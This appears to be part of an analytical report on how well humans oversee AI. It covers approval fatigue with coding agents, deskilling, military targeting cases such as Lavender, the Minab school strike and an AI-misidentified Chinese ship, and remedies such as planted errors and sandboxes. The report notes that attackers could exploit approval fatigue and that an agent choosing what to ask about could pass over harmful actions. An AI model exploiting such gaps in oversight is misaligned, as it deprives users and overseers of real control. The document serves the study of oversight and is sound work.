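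People were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the skin experiments, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. The students' confidence did not indicate whether a misleading explanation had fooled them.

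Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which participants could either read the passage or examine the AI's summary and its explanation. Both took about the same effort, so people accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. A page reference makes a case summary easier to check, but judging five fluent paragraphs on why ring vaccination is best takes as much knowledge of epidemics as judging the plan.

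Some people also prefer not to see an explanation. In a lending experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants readily used an AI's predictions but were much less eager to see explanations that might reveal unfairness when fairness would cost them money. Harvard's D^3 Institute points out that this contradicts the usual assumption that people will consult any explanation available to them.

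### Approving what AI agents do

A person who supervises an AI agent makes many small decisions instead of one large one. The user of a programming agent may decide dozens of times in an afternoon whether to let it edit a file, install a package or run a command. Each time, the user has to judge the step, remember the overall plan and foresee what the step might break.

Anthropic has reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. This does not prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the recommendations in the model of 1,000. To judge how well users review requests, we would also need to know whether the 7% they refuse are the harmful ones.

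Several developers, including Anthropic, worry about approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. It resembles automation bias, but it can occur even when a user distrusts the agent, because nobody can read closely all day. An attacker could exploit it by making an agent send many harmless requests before a harmful one.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble.

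This could be a sensible use of limited attention, with people still supervising the agent after they stop approving its steps. But the data aren't enough to tell whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, and these users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is soon enough to stop a badly written function but too late for a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account.

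*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators stay able to take over by doing the work, but when a machine does nearly all of it, they fall out of practice and then have to take over only in the most difficult moments.

The paper cites experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work. Programmers who no longer write the code also find it harder to locate even simple mistakes. Since developers commonly train models on human feedback, careless approvals could train the next model to repeat the approved behaviour.

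Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still limited to self-reports and small early experiments on tasks such as essay writing. But the mechanism is plausible and well known from other automated work. The fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues became more accurate as they gained experience, which suggests that judgment improves with practice at the task itself. Merely approving recommendations does not provide that practice, so an agriculture ministry that wanted its epidemiologists to remain able to question the forecasts would have to let them keep making some of their own.

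### Lavender

Military targeting combines most of these pressures, but most public information about it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Keating's summary of the report in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

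One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The sources said they mainly checked whether the target was a man and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts had to verify every target independently.

If the officers described the practice correctly, they could have evaluated more than they did. The raw intelligence existed and people knew how to read it, but the officers lacked the time and instructions to use it. Their check could catch a mistake when the system had marked a woman, but it would have passed every wrongly marked man. The magazine reported that the 10% figure came from checking a sample of cases by hand, which could not reveal who outside the sample had been wrongly marked.

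### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, and President Trump had denied in June that the United States was involved. The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and other outlets have repeated it.

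By that account, American intelligence still listed the building as a military site after it had stopped being one. Шафирко (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, for a Russian state broadcaster, relays that an analyst reviewing possible targets had noticed the change years earlier and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database commanders used to choose targets, so the correction never reached them. Говорит Москва's *Bloomberg узнал причину удара США по школе для девочек в Иране* dates the note to 2019 and says the database had listed the building as a naval facility. It attributes these findings to a then-unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

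The part that AI played is less clear. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), also relaying Bloomberg, lists the Maven Smart System alongside outdated data and satellite images. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders select and manage targets. It may only have passed on an old human mistake. But according to Keating, it also made possible a coordinated barrage against 1,000 targets in one day, and that pace affects how much anyone can check. One person reviewing 1,000 targets around the clock would have less than 90 seconds for each. The military had many reviewers and had presumably prepared many targets in advance, but any review before the war also missed the school.

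Unlike the official with the epidemic forecast, an approver here needed no rare expertise to catch the error before the strike exposed it. Somebody had already found the error and written it down. But an approver who saw only the target list could not have known this, and one with access to the second tool would have had to think of searching it.

Since the strike, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. These changes should help if the software can now read sources such as the analyst's tool, but if it only rereads the same old record, it will reach the same conclusion. More than a year before the strike, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*,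 had advised commanders to ask how the makers of any such system collect its data and how often they update it. Commanders can ask that without knowing anything about machine learning, and the answer might have been revealing in this case.

### The Chinese ship

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes another mistake, citing a CNN report of 18 September that relied on four anonymous sources. Earlier that year, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation when military aircraft were already in the air. One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war".

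Of the three cases, this one best supports a human veto, because someone said no in time. Its value as evidence depends on how officials found the mistake, which CNN did not report. If a commander sensed that something was wrong and demanded proof, the case supports the view that people can stop mistakes. If another analyst happened to look at the shipping records, it supports having independent channels but is little evidence about the commander. Officials may also have found the mistake by luck.

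Whoever approved the boarding could at least have asked where the identification came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or to pass on their doubts. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. A commander reading a finished report might not know that a chatbot had contributed to it. If every report had to name its sources and mark any claim that rested only on an AI system, the commander would have known which sentence to check.

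Witnesses at a congressional hearing that same week warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled targeting, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The case of the ship only partly supports their warning, because aircraft need time to reach a ship and officials used that time. A missile aimed at the same ship would have left them much less time.

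### Remedies with measured effects

A common proposal is that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants diagnose each photograph first, while others saw the AI's suggestion from the start. The two groups' final accuracy was practically the same, but those who saw the AI's suggestion first did worse when it was wrong. Among doctors who read written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher if the AI's suggestion came first.

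These results are consistent with each other if recording a judgment first makes people more independent in general. They then resist more bad advice but also more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancel out when the AI is right five times in six. That trade could still be worthwhile for a veto meant to stop rare disasters. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that the version of the research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests designing software so that users record their judgment first.

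The remedy assumes that the person has a judgment to record. An official who cannot follow an epidemic model could only guess about ring vaccination. But they could write down what they know from other sources, such as the vet's report of mixed-up samples, before a persuasive forecast makes it seem unimportant.

Planted errors are meant to keep reviewers alert. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a version of this idea in a small experiment with 24 people, who ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training later examined more of the available evidence before they accepted its diagnoses. The experience reduced their complacency but did not eliminate it.

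Planting errors also lets the ministry measure the official's catch rate. Real disasters are too rare for that, as the ministry's 40 outbreaks showed. Suppose the ministry slips 20 bad recommendations into the official's queue over a year, and the official refuses six. The best estimate of the catch rate is then 30%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%. The share of sound recommendations the official refuses is the false-refusal rate, and with both rates the ministry can calculate whether the veto improves outcomes. Somebody must intercept the planted recommendations before anyone acts on them.

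The estimate will probably be too high for a very capable adviser, because people have to invent the planted errors, which limits them to errors people can recognise. An official who refuses every plan with a misplaced decimal point might still approve every plan whose flaw no one in the ministry could have thought of.

Developers of AI agents have mostly tried to reduce the number of decisions users have to make. OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code can work freely inside a sandbox, which restricts it to certain files and websites, and asks the user for permission only to go outside it. In Anthropic's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

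The benefit can be large if people give the saved attention to the requests that remain. A user with an hour has nine seconds for each of 400 requests, but three minutes for each if only the 20 most important remain. Anthropic's figure counts requests, though, and does not measure whether users catch more harmful ones. The benefit also depends on who decides which requests reach the user. A sandbox has a fixed boundary that its designers set in advance. If the agent itself decides which actions are important enough to ask about, it will never ask the user about a harmful action that it classes as routine.
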